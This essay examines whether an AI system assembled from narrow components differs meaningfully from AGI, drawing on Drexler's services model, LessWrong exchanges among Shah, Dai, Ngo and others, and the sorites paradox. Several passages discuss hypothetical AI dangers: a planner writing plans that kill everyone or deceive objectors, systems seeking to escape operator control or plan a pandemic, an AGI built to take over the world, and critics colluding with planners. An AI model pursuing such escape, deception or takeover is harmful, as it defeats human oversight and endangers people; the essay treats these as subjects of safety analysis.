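# The "distinction without a difference" objection: can a system assembled from narrow AI components be told apart from artificial general intelligence?

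## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

The "distinction without a difference" objection is aimed at a proposal for gaining the benefits of advanced AI without the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Some people hold that developers can avoid those dangers by building only narrow AI systems, each built for and competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and joining them when a job calls for several. Critics answer that once the joined systems can do what an AGI could do, the word "narrow" no longer marks a difference that matters. The objection has no recognised originator or founding text under this name. Different people argue different parts of it in forum threads, definitions of AGI and AI policy disputes, so any full statement of it is a reconstruction.

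An imaginary system shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a company builds twenty narrow AI programs. One translates, one transcribes speech, one reads medical scans, one plays chess, one plans routes, and the rest write code, draft contracts, forecast prices and so on. The company then adds a program that takes requests from users. A hospital asks it to get tissue samples from Lyon to Osaka by Thursday with the necessary paperwork. The program splits the request, sends the flights to the route planner and the customs letter to the contract drafter, passes the draft to the translator, and returns a schedule and a letter in Japanese. No part of the system learns anything after the company finishes building it.

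The builder says the company has made only narrow tools, such as a chess program that cannot translate and a translator that cannot plan a route. The critic has watched the combined system handle whatever people ask of it, and says the company has built an AGI and given it another name.

Each of the twenty programs is a component, a separately built part with its own inputs, outputs and task. The coordinator is the program that splits requests, sends out the pieces and combines the results. Together, the coordinator and components make up the assembled system. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. The working definition of AGI does not include goals, so a system could qualify as an AGI without being an agent. The example system answers a request and stops, so it is not an agent. It would become one if its builder gave the coordinator a standing goal and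 let it spend weeks checking results and sending new requests to the components, even though no component had changed.

### The position under attack

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) separates narrow-purpose AI, which advanced dramatically over the past decade, from general-purpose AI, which advanced only in the last several years, and asks how far humanity should go. On the essay's website, he argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI without AGI by using "Tool AI", which stays under human control and does not rival or replace people. He sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. The least troubling systems are strong in only one of these. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and other systems are highly capable but narrow and easy to control.

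This classification is harder to apply when components are joined. Each of the twenty programs may be capable and narrow, which puts it among the least troubling systems, but the assembled system is capable and appears general. Anyone who still wants to count the assembled system among the least troubling has to explain why its components should determine its classification when users deal with the system as a whole.

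The objection does not apply to narrow tools that people use one at a time. A hospital clerk who opens a route planner, reads the answer and then opens a translation program is coordinating the tools herself, and any general intelligence in the arrangement is hers. The dispute begins when software does that coordinating instead of a person.

### The charge in informal logic

To accuse someone of drawing a distinction without a difference is to say that two things with different names are, for the matter at hand, the same. The fault is easy to commit because careful thinkers draw distinctions all the time. Palomar College's *Phantom Distinction* points out that a speaker can imitate careful thinking by drawing a distinction where there is no difference or where the difference is too small to matter. Jeremy Bentham's *Book of Fallacies* (1824) calls this fault "sham distinctions". A related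 legal maxim is *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles").

The definition in Logically Fallacious' *Distinction Without a Difference* usefully adds that the two positions are the same "at least in practice or practical terms". Its example is Sergio, who would never consider taking dancing lessons but is happy to have a friend's colleague teach him to dance. There is no difference between the two for anyone who wants to know whether Sergio is willing to learn, but there may be a large one for a dance school that wants to know whether he will pay a fee.

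So a difference is always a difference for some purpose, as one of Palomar College's own examples illustrates. A speaker insists that a certificate of live birth is not a birth certificate. A hospital issues one, and a public agency copies the information from it into the other, so the distinction is empty for proving where someone was born. But a copyist can make a mistake, and Palomar College concedes that the hospital's document then carries more authority, so someone checking the information for errors needs the distinction.

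The separateness of the example system's parts likewise matters to some people and not to others. An engineer who has to repair the system cares a great deal that it consists of twenty separate programs, because she can take out the translator, test it alone and replace it. The hospital that wants its samples in Osaka has no reason to care. The builder claims that the system lacks the dangers of AGI, so the critic has to show only that having separate parts makes no relevant difference to danger, not that the system and an AGI are alike in every respect. The critic cannot show this just by pointing to what the system can do for the hospital.

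### The dispute in practice

An early version of the argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, in the thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. The original poster worried that a $15 million investment in the AI company Vicarious would lead to much more funding for AGI projects. One commenter guessed that AGI was more likely to come from extending a working driverless car than from an academic program, and another added that evolution had seemingly produced general intelligence by stacking narrow modules. A sceptic replied that Legoland is also made of stacked bricks, but nobody could derive it by generalising a two-by-two blue square.

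The reply works well against the driverless car but only partly against the stack of modules, because Legoland is made of bricks. The discussion had confused whether a narrow design can grow into a general one with whether many narrow designs, joined together, amount to a general one. One commenter answered no to the first question and yes to the second, writing that current narrow AIs were unlikely to generalise into AGI but contained parts that people could use to build one.

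A commenter then claimed that gradual improvement cannot overcome the shortcomings of narrow designs, because at some point the designer meets a mathematical problem that the design cannot solve. The proposed answer was to add a parallel module for the new problem and "a supervisory module to arbitrate between them", citing Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, a book that explains the mind as a crowd of simple processes. This is a small version of the assembled system, and the best reply in the thread is about the work it requires. A builder who has modules for driving a car, walking, stacking small objects and playing guitar still has to write a conversation module when somebody needs to talk to the system, and its skill at driving does not make that job easier.

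That reply suggests that nothing learned in one module helps with the next, so the builder has to do new work for every new kind of task, but it does not prove that joined modules could never do everything a person can. The modular side answered that human intelligence grew out of a fish brain with modules haphazardly attached, and that no evidence shows general intelligence to be more than a large collection of specialised modules. The sceptic pointed out that evolution and engineers work differently and that evolution took three million years. Nobody in the thread had run an experiment. The fish brain example may show that adding parts can end in general intelligence, but it leaves open whether the parts stayed narrow along the way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) also broke general intelligence down into internally specialised processes, but he described them as interdependent,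 and the twenty programs in the example are not, at least not yet.

By 2023, the builder's proposal could be carried out with existing software. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat model, played chess worse than a beginner at the time and often proposed illegal moves. Stockfish, a free chess engine, could beat any human and could not make an illegal move, because its programmers had written the rules into it. With a little ordinary code to pass moves between the conversation and Stockfish, the combined system could chat and play superhuman chess. A builder could add the image generator Midjourney for pictures, a speech program for a voice, and the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha for the sums that ChatGPT got wrong. A combination of models could also produce a video essay with little human work, with one writing the script, another reading it aloud, and a third drawing the illustrations. These examples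 describe the software of 2023 and don't show what a single model can do now.

The engineering case for joining narrow components does not depend on those weaknesses. A specialist program has inputs, outputs and a training objective that fit its task, so it can often do the task more efficiently than a generalist. A very capable general model that had to win a chess game might well call a chess engine, much as people who could learn to multiply long numbers in their heads use a calculator. Joining components might also be safer, because a malevolent chess engine could output only chess moves and so would have little means of escape. This safety benefit is less likely if the coordinator can alter its components or build new ones for each job, which the example system cannot do.

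In the 2023 combination, the chat model, not Stockfish, had to recognise that a user wanted to play chess and keep up the conversation around the game. Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, classifies hybrids by which part coordinates them. He still counts a chat model joined to Wolfram Alpha as a system of the ChatGPT type, so long as the language model does most of the coordinating and deals with the user. If the language model is one part among many and something else coordinates, he puts the system in another class. This classification leaves the builder of the example system with an awkward choice of coordinator. If the coordinator recognises only a fixed list of request types, it is narrow, and the system will fail when a request falls outside the list. A coordinator that can make sense of almost any request may not be a narrow program, in which case the builder has not used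 only narrow parts.

### Two ideas of generality

Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" through a 2005 book and a series of conferences that followed. By his account, a narrow system is intelligent only at a specific set of tasks, cannot apply what it has learned in contexts very unlike those it has seen, and cannot interpret its tasks flexibly in light of the wider world. As a result, humans usually have to reprogram it after even a small change in the context or specification.

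In 2014 Goertzel proposed that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying systems with much less of either. He called this the "core AGI hypothesis". He reports that most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked under some version of it, while many people who came to the subject through the recent successes of deep neural networks expect incremental improvement to lead to AGI. The LessWrong essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* contains a starker version, in which a system either is an AGI or is not, and an AGI works in qualitatively different ways from anything short of it.

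In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) describes AGI as the attempt to build a single system that handles all or most of what narrow systems do, "in a coordinated fashion", and so matches human intelligence. A narrow system typically does only the one thing its designers made it for, so a chess program cannot solve algebra problems or see. Rapaport gives this definition as part of his answer to two authors who think AGI impossible, and he does not use it to judge assembled systems. Applied to the example, though, it supports most of the critic's case. The system has a coordinator, and it handles the required tasks if its twenty programs cover enough of them. It is still open whether the system is "single" and whether the coordinator's splitting and combining is the right sort of coordination.

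Goertzel's idea of generality gives the builder a stronger argument. In 2023 he proposed the phrase "closed-scope" for systems like GPT-4, whose range of tasks was broad compared with any one person's but was limited by what people had already put on the Internet. The builder of the example system could say that it too is broad but closed-scope. The critic's best answer is that a system can handle a new problem by combining fixed components in a new way, just as a person can use a fixed set of workshop tools to make an object nobody has made before. The objection depends partly on whether such recombination is generalisation, or only looks like it until a problem comes along that no combination can solve.

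The two thinkers disagree less about parts than this contrast suggests. Goertzel co-designed OpenCog, a framework that combines symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods in one shared structure, and he thinks language models could be a significant component of an AGI. He also draws on a model of the human mind as a set of modules with distinct functions, and attributes part of human intelligence to the close interaction among them. General and narrow systems could therefore differ in kind even if an AGI is made of parts. But if Goertzel is right, adding more parts and a dispatcher is not enough to make a narrow system general.

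### The objection in five lines

Put as an argument, the critic's case runs as follows.

1. Joined components could do every task by which people define AGI.
2. Joined, they count as one system.
3. General intelligence depends on what a system can do, not on how its makers built it.
4. So the assembled system is AGI.
5. The danger of AGI comes from what it can do, so the label "narrow" removes none of it.

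Anyone who accepts lines 1 to 3 has to accept line 4. Line 1, the claim about tasks, often rests on a sorites argument, which reaches a doubtful conclusion through many small steps, here by adding one component at a time. The guitar-module reply is relevant to line 1, and so is the choice of definition, since a formal measure of intelligence may demand far more than a list of human jobs. Line 2 is hardest to defend when the parts are loosely connected, as in Eric Drexler's services model. That model, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as many bounded services instead of one general agent. The critic can support line 3 with Rapaport's view that AGI has to match what human cognition does but need not copy how the brain does it. The LessWrong essay's claim that an AGI works in a qualitatively different way gives the builder a reason to examine the system's internal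 workings, though differences there could also show up in what the system can do.

Line 5, unlike the others, does not depend on whether the system counts as AGI. If an assembled system could design a weapon or run a large fraud, proving that it fell short of AGI would not help its victims. The critic could therefore concede that the system is not AGI and still show that it is dangerous. Likewise, the builder can grant that the system counts as AGI and still maintain that it is safer than other AGIs, because it pursues no goal of its own or because its operators can read every message between the coordinator and the components.

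## The services model and the dispute over whether it is AGI

The fullest defence of building AI in separate parts accepts much of the objection. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could get everything useful in an AGI from a growing collection of AI services, without ever building a single general agent. Unlike the builder of the example system, he does not deny that his collection is an AGI. His report is subtitled "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", and he headed one passage "Integrated, extensible AI services constitute general artificial intelligence". He disputes that general intelligence has to take the form of an AGI agent, meaning one unified system that acts in the world on its own goals and transforms itself to get better at reaching them.

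Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had made a similar argument in his earlier field, nanotechnology, where he argued for manufacturing with atomic precision instead of tiny machines that copy themselves. Ngo had discussed the services model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions.

### What makes a service bounded

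The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a task with bounded results, resources and time. These bounds don't limit what the system knows. Drexler's main example is translation, where the system takes in a text, puts out a text and is finished. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler has no objection to it having superhuman knowledge of them all. He argues that if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only to apply that knowledge to translation.

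A service can therefore have broad knowledge even though it performs a narrow task. Drexler's translator might contain enough knowledge of chemistry to run a laboratory, but it still counts as a service because it uses that knowledge only to translate.

A service may also be a limited kind of agent. Shah counts systems that learn by trial and reward as services, so long as they act in episodes with a fixed end, and he would also count a factory robot that carries out behaviour it has already learned. Drexler separates learning from competence for the same reason. Developers can use a powerful learning method to produce a system that does its job well and never learns again. People tend to conflate learning and competence because humans usually become good at something by doing it, and they keep learning on the job.

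### How the services add up to general intelligence

With thousands of services available, each request still has to reach the right ones. Drexler proposes to do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place items in a space of many dimensions so that similar items lie close together. Each service gets a position based on the tasks it does well. Each request gets a position too, and the system passes it to nearby services. Drexler describes this as tiling the space of tasks. Each service covers a patch of the space, and with enough services there are few gaps.

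Suppose a user asks the example system to find the fault in an engine from a recording of its noise. None of the twenty programs is close to that request, so the system would fail. Drexler's version would send the request to a service that builds other services. As Shah explains, that service might train a new system for the job or combine existing ones. Creating a service is itself a task, so a collection that includes such a service can in principle extend itself to any task, which is why Drexler calls the collection comprehensive.

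Drexler also divides the work of building services into tasks, which include interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, developing and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. He argues that AI could eventually do all of this. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks of every kind, and these include the parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do. In his account, the research will speed up as its own results feed back into it. He expects this feedback to occur across the whole field of research and development, rather than within a single program that rewrites itself. In 2019 he acknowledged that people still had to define what the automated methods searched for, and he expected that to continue for some time.

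The example system has no such service, so by Drexler's standard it is not yet comprehensive. If the company added a service that builds components, the system would gain new abilities without any change to the translator or the chess program. Goertzel's complaint that humans have to reprogram a narrow system after even a small change in its task would then still apply to each component, but not to the system as a whole.

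Drexler argues that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, in which people with different knowledge divide the labour, and that AI systems with broad abilities will likewise coordinate narrower ones. He adds that AI systems trained on tasks that look indivisible tend to divide the labour internally. On this view, a single opaque AGI would have to contain much the same division of work, but its developers could not see it.

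### The difference Drexler claims

Much of the worry about AGI concerns a system that behaves as if it scored every possible future and chose its actions to maximize the score. Economists call such a score a utility function. Drexler argues that a system made of many agents need not behave this way, even if each agent does.

A standard paradox of voting shows how that can happen. Suppose three planning services each rank three delivery routes, and the coordinator follows the majority. One service ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score u can explain the majority's choices, even though each service's ranking is consistent, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

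This proves that a group of agents need not act as one maximiser, but some groups could. If the three services had the same ranking, or if the coordinator always followed the same service, the group's choices would fit a single score. The builder of a particular system would still have to show that its parts' combined choices do not.

Whether a set of services amounts to AGI may depend on how developers train them. A commenter on Shah's summary, jvmncs, imagined one language service that supplies a keyboard's auto-correct, several text classifiers and a translation program. Each could send its errors back to the language service, which would use them to improve the representation of language they all share. jvmncs conjectured that a network of services trained together this way would be equivalent to some utility-maximising agent. Shah broadly agreed that there is a spectrum between separate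 services and a single trained system. He expected the shared representation to become steadily harder for people to read as training fitted the services to one another.

Drexler next argues that optimisation, the process by which training improves a system's performance at a task, tightly constrains a system when it is strong and the task is bounded, because every resource spent on something else lowers performance. People often assume instead that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Shah compares a racing car, optimised for speed, with a bus, optimised for carrying passengers. Neither becomes a generally capable vehicle as it improves. Similarly, a program that spent effort looking for strange plans to escape its operators' control would usually find none that helped with the task, so training would favour programs that did not look for them.

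The commenters were less sure. One, ESRogs, thought a program could become far better than any human at the board game Go without ever deciding to seize more computers, and asked how much less bounded a task could get before this stopped being true. Shah suggested that a system would need practice at escaping before it could do so well, and that training would discourage the early failed attempts. Donald Hobson replied that an algorithm that got stuck in its habits so easily would be neither very intelligent nor very useful, since people can often see that a good plan exists and carry it out on the first try. Two years later, Shah moved towards this view. He wrote that a system that wanted to start a pandemic would read genetics textbooks until it was confident in its plan, rather than learn by trying and failing. Drexler's argument is strongest for tasks like translation, where plans for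 acting outside the task are useless, and weaker for a service whose task is to make plans.

The remaining difference is that engineers can control what passes between the parts. Drexler argues that even if nobody understands how a service works inside, developers can constrain what it does by limiting the information and resources it receives. In the example system, the translator receives the customs letter but not the flight schedule, so an engineer can be sure, without knowing how the translator works, that it is not using the schedule. Developers can also supply an ability from outside, such as arithmetic through a calculator, so that the service never has to develop it. Shah adds that operators can monitor which other services each service calls and notice, for example, if a chess program starts requesting medical scans.

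These differences can all hold even if the whole system is generally intelligent. One participant in the online discussion recalled Drexler telling him privately that comprehensive AI services are a form of AGI, just not an agent-like one. He was recalling the remark some time later, but it agrees with the headings in Drexler's report. Drexler later wrote, in 2023, that the ability to develop and coordinate general services amounts to general intelligence by any behavioural definition. He therefore accepts the objection's claim that an assembled system can be an AGI, but disputes that this makes the system dangerous.

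John Maxwell, another commenter on Shah's summary, explained how someone can hold both views. He thought that generality and the pursuit of goals were probably independent. A developer could then replace the specialised method inside every service with one fully general learning method without making the services any more like agents.

### Why nobody would join the services into an agent

If the services can do everything, somebody could presumably connect them and give the result a goal. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked why someone would not "create an AGI by cobbling together a bunch of AI services" as soon as it was possible. Drexler expects powerful services to exist for some time before any powerful AGI agent, and expects people to use that time to build defences. If the services are easy to connect, that time may be very short.

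Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that there would be little reason to build an AGI, because the services could already perform any task it could. Shah did not fully believe this, since he thought unified agents worked better. Dai had already suggested a compelling reason to build one, which was to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah supposed Drexler would say that an AGI could not do this, because it would not be much more capable than the services already in use. Dai doubted that this was Drexler's position, since Drexler wrote at length about how to defend the world against AGI agents specifically. Dai's best guess was that Drexler thought an AGI agent would require conceptual breakthroughs that services would not, but Dai could not see why it would.

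Shah offered one reason, which was that the methods of the time produced systems that looked ahead only over a limited period, and nobody knew how to train one to plan over a very long period. He suggested that two bounded services could do long tasks instead. A plan maker would think for an hour and write a plan, and a plan executor would read it and carry out the next step. Together they could do almost anything. Shah argued at first that the pair would have none of the dangerous subgoals that people expect of an AGI agent, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, which are useful for nearly any long-term goal.

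Dai asked what would happen if someone told the plan maker to cure cancer. Stopping after an hour would not prevent it from writing a plan that kills everyone or deceives the people who might object. Shah conceded that he had been wrong, because the plan could contain dangerous subgoals even though the plan maker would have none of its own. He still thought this problem was easier to deal with, because people can read a plan before anyone acts on it, but he admitted that he could not say exactly why.

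The plan maker and plan executor come closer to the objection's own case than anything else in the exchange. Both parts are bounded and neither has a lasting goal, yet a user could hardly tell the pair from an agent while it was working through a plan. Shah thought Drexler would still not call it an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards a single goal and its aim depended on what a user asked for. The pair does differ from an agent whose plans are hidden, because it produces a written plan that an operator can check. That difference protects people only if somebody checks the plan, and Dai had imagined a user in a hurry who removes that step.

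Peter McCluskey, who also joined the discussion, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task for any service. As he read Drexler, people should break such a goal into narrower tasks, and responsible organisations would be expected to restrict access to services that can plan on a large scale. McCluskey called this one of the weakest parts of the analysis, because it assumes that those organisations will develop such services well before anyone else. He was less worried about combining ordinary services, such as a robot car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. That combination did not sound dangerous to him, though he admitted he had spent only a few minutes looking for dangers.

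The example system looks more like McCluskey's collection than Dai's pair. It can plan a route, but it has no program that takes an arbitrary goal and works out how to reach it. If the company's coordinator can do that, it is a plan maker, even if the company calls it a dispatcher. Shah and Dai eventually agreed that an important point of disagreement was whether services could easily be combined into an AGI, and Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough that everyone must accept them.

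### Whether a single system would do the work better

Shah's main disagreement with Drexler is about performance. End-to-end training teaches one network a whole job, from raw input to final answer, without telling it how to divide the work. Shah observed that this had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to arrive first because structured methods work with less computing power. Once developers could make a single general system, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks.

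Drexler answered in emails that Shah published with his permission. He argued that people think an AGI agent would be simpler and better integrated than a set of services only because they ignore its internal machinery. The agent needs some mechanism to connect its skill at chemistry with its skill at planning, and engineers could use the same mechanism to connect separate services. For example, services can exchange embeddings instead of words, and developers can train services together when those services often work on the same jobs.

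Drexler also denied that end-to-end training could be extended to general intelligence as a whole. He argued that a general system has to do a huge variety of tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, so its abilities form a network that is much wider than it is deep. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek, celestial mechanics and traffic planning, for example, have few direct connections. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves and would hold even for minds without human limits. Shah suspected that the connections seem sparse because human minds are small, but said he did not know how to argue for this.

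A commenter who writes as lemonhope suggested a way to test whether skill at one narrow task helps with another. Developers could train one network to play the computer game Mario and another to translate Greek, connect their internal layers, and continue training. If skill at Mario helps with Greek, the connections should strengthen. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried this.

Shah later restated his forecast in a way that partly accommodates both sides. He argued that, with enough data, computing power and model size, a single trained system will do better than a structured one on any task, at least for the kind of cases it was trained on. Harder tasks require more of these resources. At any given time, people will therefore use structured systems for the hardest tasks they can manage. As resources grow, single systems will take over those tasks, and people will build new structured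 systems for harder ones. He expected this pattern to last until AI reached human level and a little beyond. He also agreed with Drexler that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar cases.

If Shah is right, a system assembled from narrow parts may be a real alternative to a single AGI for a while and then lose the competition. The distinction between them would still be meaningful, but a policy of building only assembled systems would carry a disadvantage that grows as single systems improve.

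### Ngo's case for convergence

Ngo objects to the services model because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He accepts that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he disagrees with the model's account of what happens afterwards.

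Ngo begins with tasks that do not divide into separate services. While writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much of his other knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split this work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. Similarly, an engineer designing an instrument may find that the best fix for a problem with the laser is a different algorithm, or that the customer never needed the feature that caused the problem. These solutions are hard to notice unless one mind knows about the laser, the algorithm and the customer.

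Ngo allows that an AGI could have modules. He objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does, because learned divisions of labour tend to work better than those people design. Drexler cannot easily drop the requirement. If any part that does useful computing counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and a human-like AGI would count as a collection of services while being unsafe in all the standard ways. This is the best argument in the dispute for the view that having parts makes no difference by itself. Drexler's distinction between services and AGI then depends on people knowing what the parts are for.

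Shah used policing as an example of the division that Drexler needs. Watching surveillance footage for broken rules is a bounded task that people had already begun to automate, even though policing as a whole looks like work for an agent with goals. Dai asked who would deal with the threats that the surveillance missed. Shah agreed that this was harder, and hoped that people could break it down too, until none of the pieces looked like an agent. The economist Robin Hanson, discussing Drexler's report, also treated how finely tasks divide as a central issue. A system can do great things with individually modest parts if tasks divide finely, but tasks that only divide into large pieces will require some parts to be nearly as broad as an AGI.

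Ngo argues that even if tasks can be divided up, people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Many services would need similar faculties, so merging them would be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if the merged system could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. He says that system would no longer be a service, but the kind of AGI that people were originally worried about.

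Ngo expects business to push in the same direction. Once a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy one AI suggests or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The company's AI services then merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, and someone may well give it a goal with no limits, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

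Drexler answers that people have good reasons to keep the important decisions. In a battle or a fast market, the need for speed may force them to leave tactical choices to a machine. Strategic decisions depend more on quality than speed, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest excellent options to a person. He expects senior decision-makers to want to keep their authority. But they may keep little of it if they approve whatever the system suggests. They would then be like a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive but does not run the company.

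Ngo also doubts that the coordinator can stay bounded. To combine services for any task, it would need a broad understanding of the world, great skill at planning, and enough time to finish a complex plan. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services as well. Their disagreement would then again be about how well a system divided this way can compete. To rely on Drexler's defence, the builder of the example system therefore has to check the twenty programs and also say what the coordinator knows, how long it works on a request, and whether it carries anything over to the next one.

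### Soares's dilemma and the open agency model

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, presents the same worry as a dilemma. He argues that either the separate parts lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, so joining them will not produce it, or one of the parts already contains it, so separating them has achieved nothing. The builder of the example system faces a version of this dilemma when choosing a coordinator.

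Drexler rejects this view. He argues that engineers usually solve problems by improving many components and combining them, and that it is a mistake to ask which part solves the hard problem. An aeroplane can fly although none of its parts can. He also denies that his model plays down general intelligence, since he offers the model as an account of how people might implement such intelligence. He sees no reason why knowledge and skills on the scale of a society must sit in one "undifferentiated blob of computation".

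The aeroplane shows that a whole can do what none of its parts can, which in principle answers the first half of the dilemma. It does not show that intelligence works the same way. Drexler answers the second half differently, with what he calls the open agency model, which resembles a well-run organisation more than a marketplace of services. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Further systems carry out the chosen plan within a set budget and schedule, while others monitor the results. The critics compete to find flaws and keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to trade favours with the systems whose plans they judge.

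Under this arrangement, one of the parts can be generally intelligent without causing disaster. A broadly capable model can serve as a critic, and its role limits what it does even though its abilities go far beyond that role. One objection is that such an organisation reacts more slowly than a single agent and could lose to one in a conflict. Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy partly answers this, but only if the conflict leaves time for strategy.

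The open agency model answers Soares, but the builder of the example system may not want to accept what that answer requires. The builder argued that every component is narrow. Drexler does not need that claim, because in his model safety comes from the roles, the checks and the people who make the choices. Anyone who uses his defence has to give up the claim that narrow components keep the system safe, and has to show that the components keep to their roles.

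### How the forecast has fared

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models turned out to be single systems with a broad range of abilities. In 2023 he acknowledged that they made general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that they significantly weakened his argument that such agents would be more complex than services. He also thought that much about the new systems fitted his model, since developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and linking them to other models and tools. This practice is now common, and a general model often serves as the coordinator as well as one or more of the components. He predicted that same year that the services people deal with directly would come to act as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", and he still expected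 their structure to make them easier to direct and monitor.

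## The argument that adds one component at a time

Drexler accepts that his collection of services is a general intelligence, but the company that built the example system denies that its twenty connected programs are one. It argues that a chess program on its own is obviously not an AGI, and that connecting one more narrow program to a system that is not an AGI cannot turn it into one. Since the company connected only narrow programs, one at a time, it concludes that it never built an AGI.

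The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox (from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap), which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, neither do two, and if two do not, neither do three. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

### The builder's argument and the critic's reply

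The example system has twenty components and a coordinator. Suppose the company starts with only the chess program at stage 0, adds the coordinator at stage 1, and then connects one more component at each stage. The system then has two components at stage 2 and all twenty at stage 20. N(k) stands for "the system at stage k is not an AGI". The builder's argument runs as follows.

1. N(0).
2. For every k from 0 to 19, if N(k), then N(k + 1).
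3. Therefore N(20).

The second statement is the tolerance premise, the claim that adding one part never turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is. The philosopher Crispin Wright used "tolerance" for the way some words still apply to a thing after it changes slightly. The builder needs only the rule that A and "if A, then B" give B, applied twenty times, to reach the conclusion. Someone who rejects the conclusion but keeps ordinary logic must therefore reject one of the premises, and nobody wants to say that a chess program is an AGI.

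The tolerance premise is persuasive because each step looks small. If the system at stage 12 is not an AGI, it is hard to believe that adding a program for reading medical scans would make it one. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington notes that people reason like this in everyday life, as when a dieter does not care about the difference one chocolate will make. A company that asks whether each new component turns its system into an AGI will probably answer no every time.

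The critic uses the same three statements but starts by denying the conclusion. The finished system does whatever people ask of it, so the critic concludes that it is an AGI, that N(20) is therefore false, and that the tolerance premise must be false too. Both arguments are valid, but the builder is sure that the tolerance premise is true, while the critic is sure that N(20) is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), an argument must meet three conditions to be an instance of the paradox. The cases must form an ordered series, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the term must be true of the case at one end and false of the one at the other. The builder and the critic disagree about whether the example meets the third condition. If "not an AGI" is true of both the chess program and the finished system, there is no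 paradox, and the builder has proved something true.

Some arguments of this form reach a true conclusion. Suppose the company had bought twenty chess programs. One chess program is not an AGI, adding another never produces one, and all twenty together can still only play chess. Whether twenty different components are more like a heap of wheat or a stack of chess programs depends on what the finished system can do, which the form of the argument doesn't show.

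### What follows if there is no sharp boundary

Because the term "AGI" is vague, there is no sharp boundary between systems that are AGIs and systems that are not. People who think about a series like this tend to also infer that there is no real difference between the two, and that the system at the far end is an AGI, but neither claim follows from the term's vagueness.

Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes one prominent use of such arguments, which is to show that a word has borderline cases and then argue that something interesting follows. A borderline case is one that no amount of investigation can settle. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not help. Likewise, an engineer might know everything about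 the system at stage 15 and still be unable to say whether it is an AGI.

Many people who write about AI accept that the term "AGI" has no precise boundary. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related points. She adds that fuzziness is not always a fault, since love, justice and freedom are fuzzy too, and that the details of AGI mattered less when it was far away.

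A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, passed on a similar analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord. Some friends are hiking up a mountain into cloud, and the air gets mistier until they can hardly see. They may never agree on when they entered the cloud, and it may not matter, except that people in a cloud need to rope themselves together so that nobody gets lost. They can have good reason to use the rope even if they cannot say where the cloud began.

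The continuum fallacy is to conclude that the ends of a series do not differ because there is no sharp boundary between them. Some people are bald and others have plenty of hair, although no single hair separates the two groups. The mathematician Robert Duncan Luce gave an example showing that indifference between neighbours in a series does not imply indifference between its ends. A woman prefers 3 grams of sugar in her coffee to 15 grams. She has no preference between 3.00 and 3.03 grams, or between any other two amounts 0.03 grams apart. It takes 400 such steps to get from 3 grams to 15, but she still prefers the first cup to the last.

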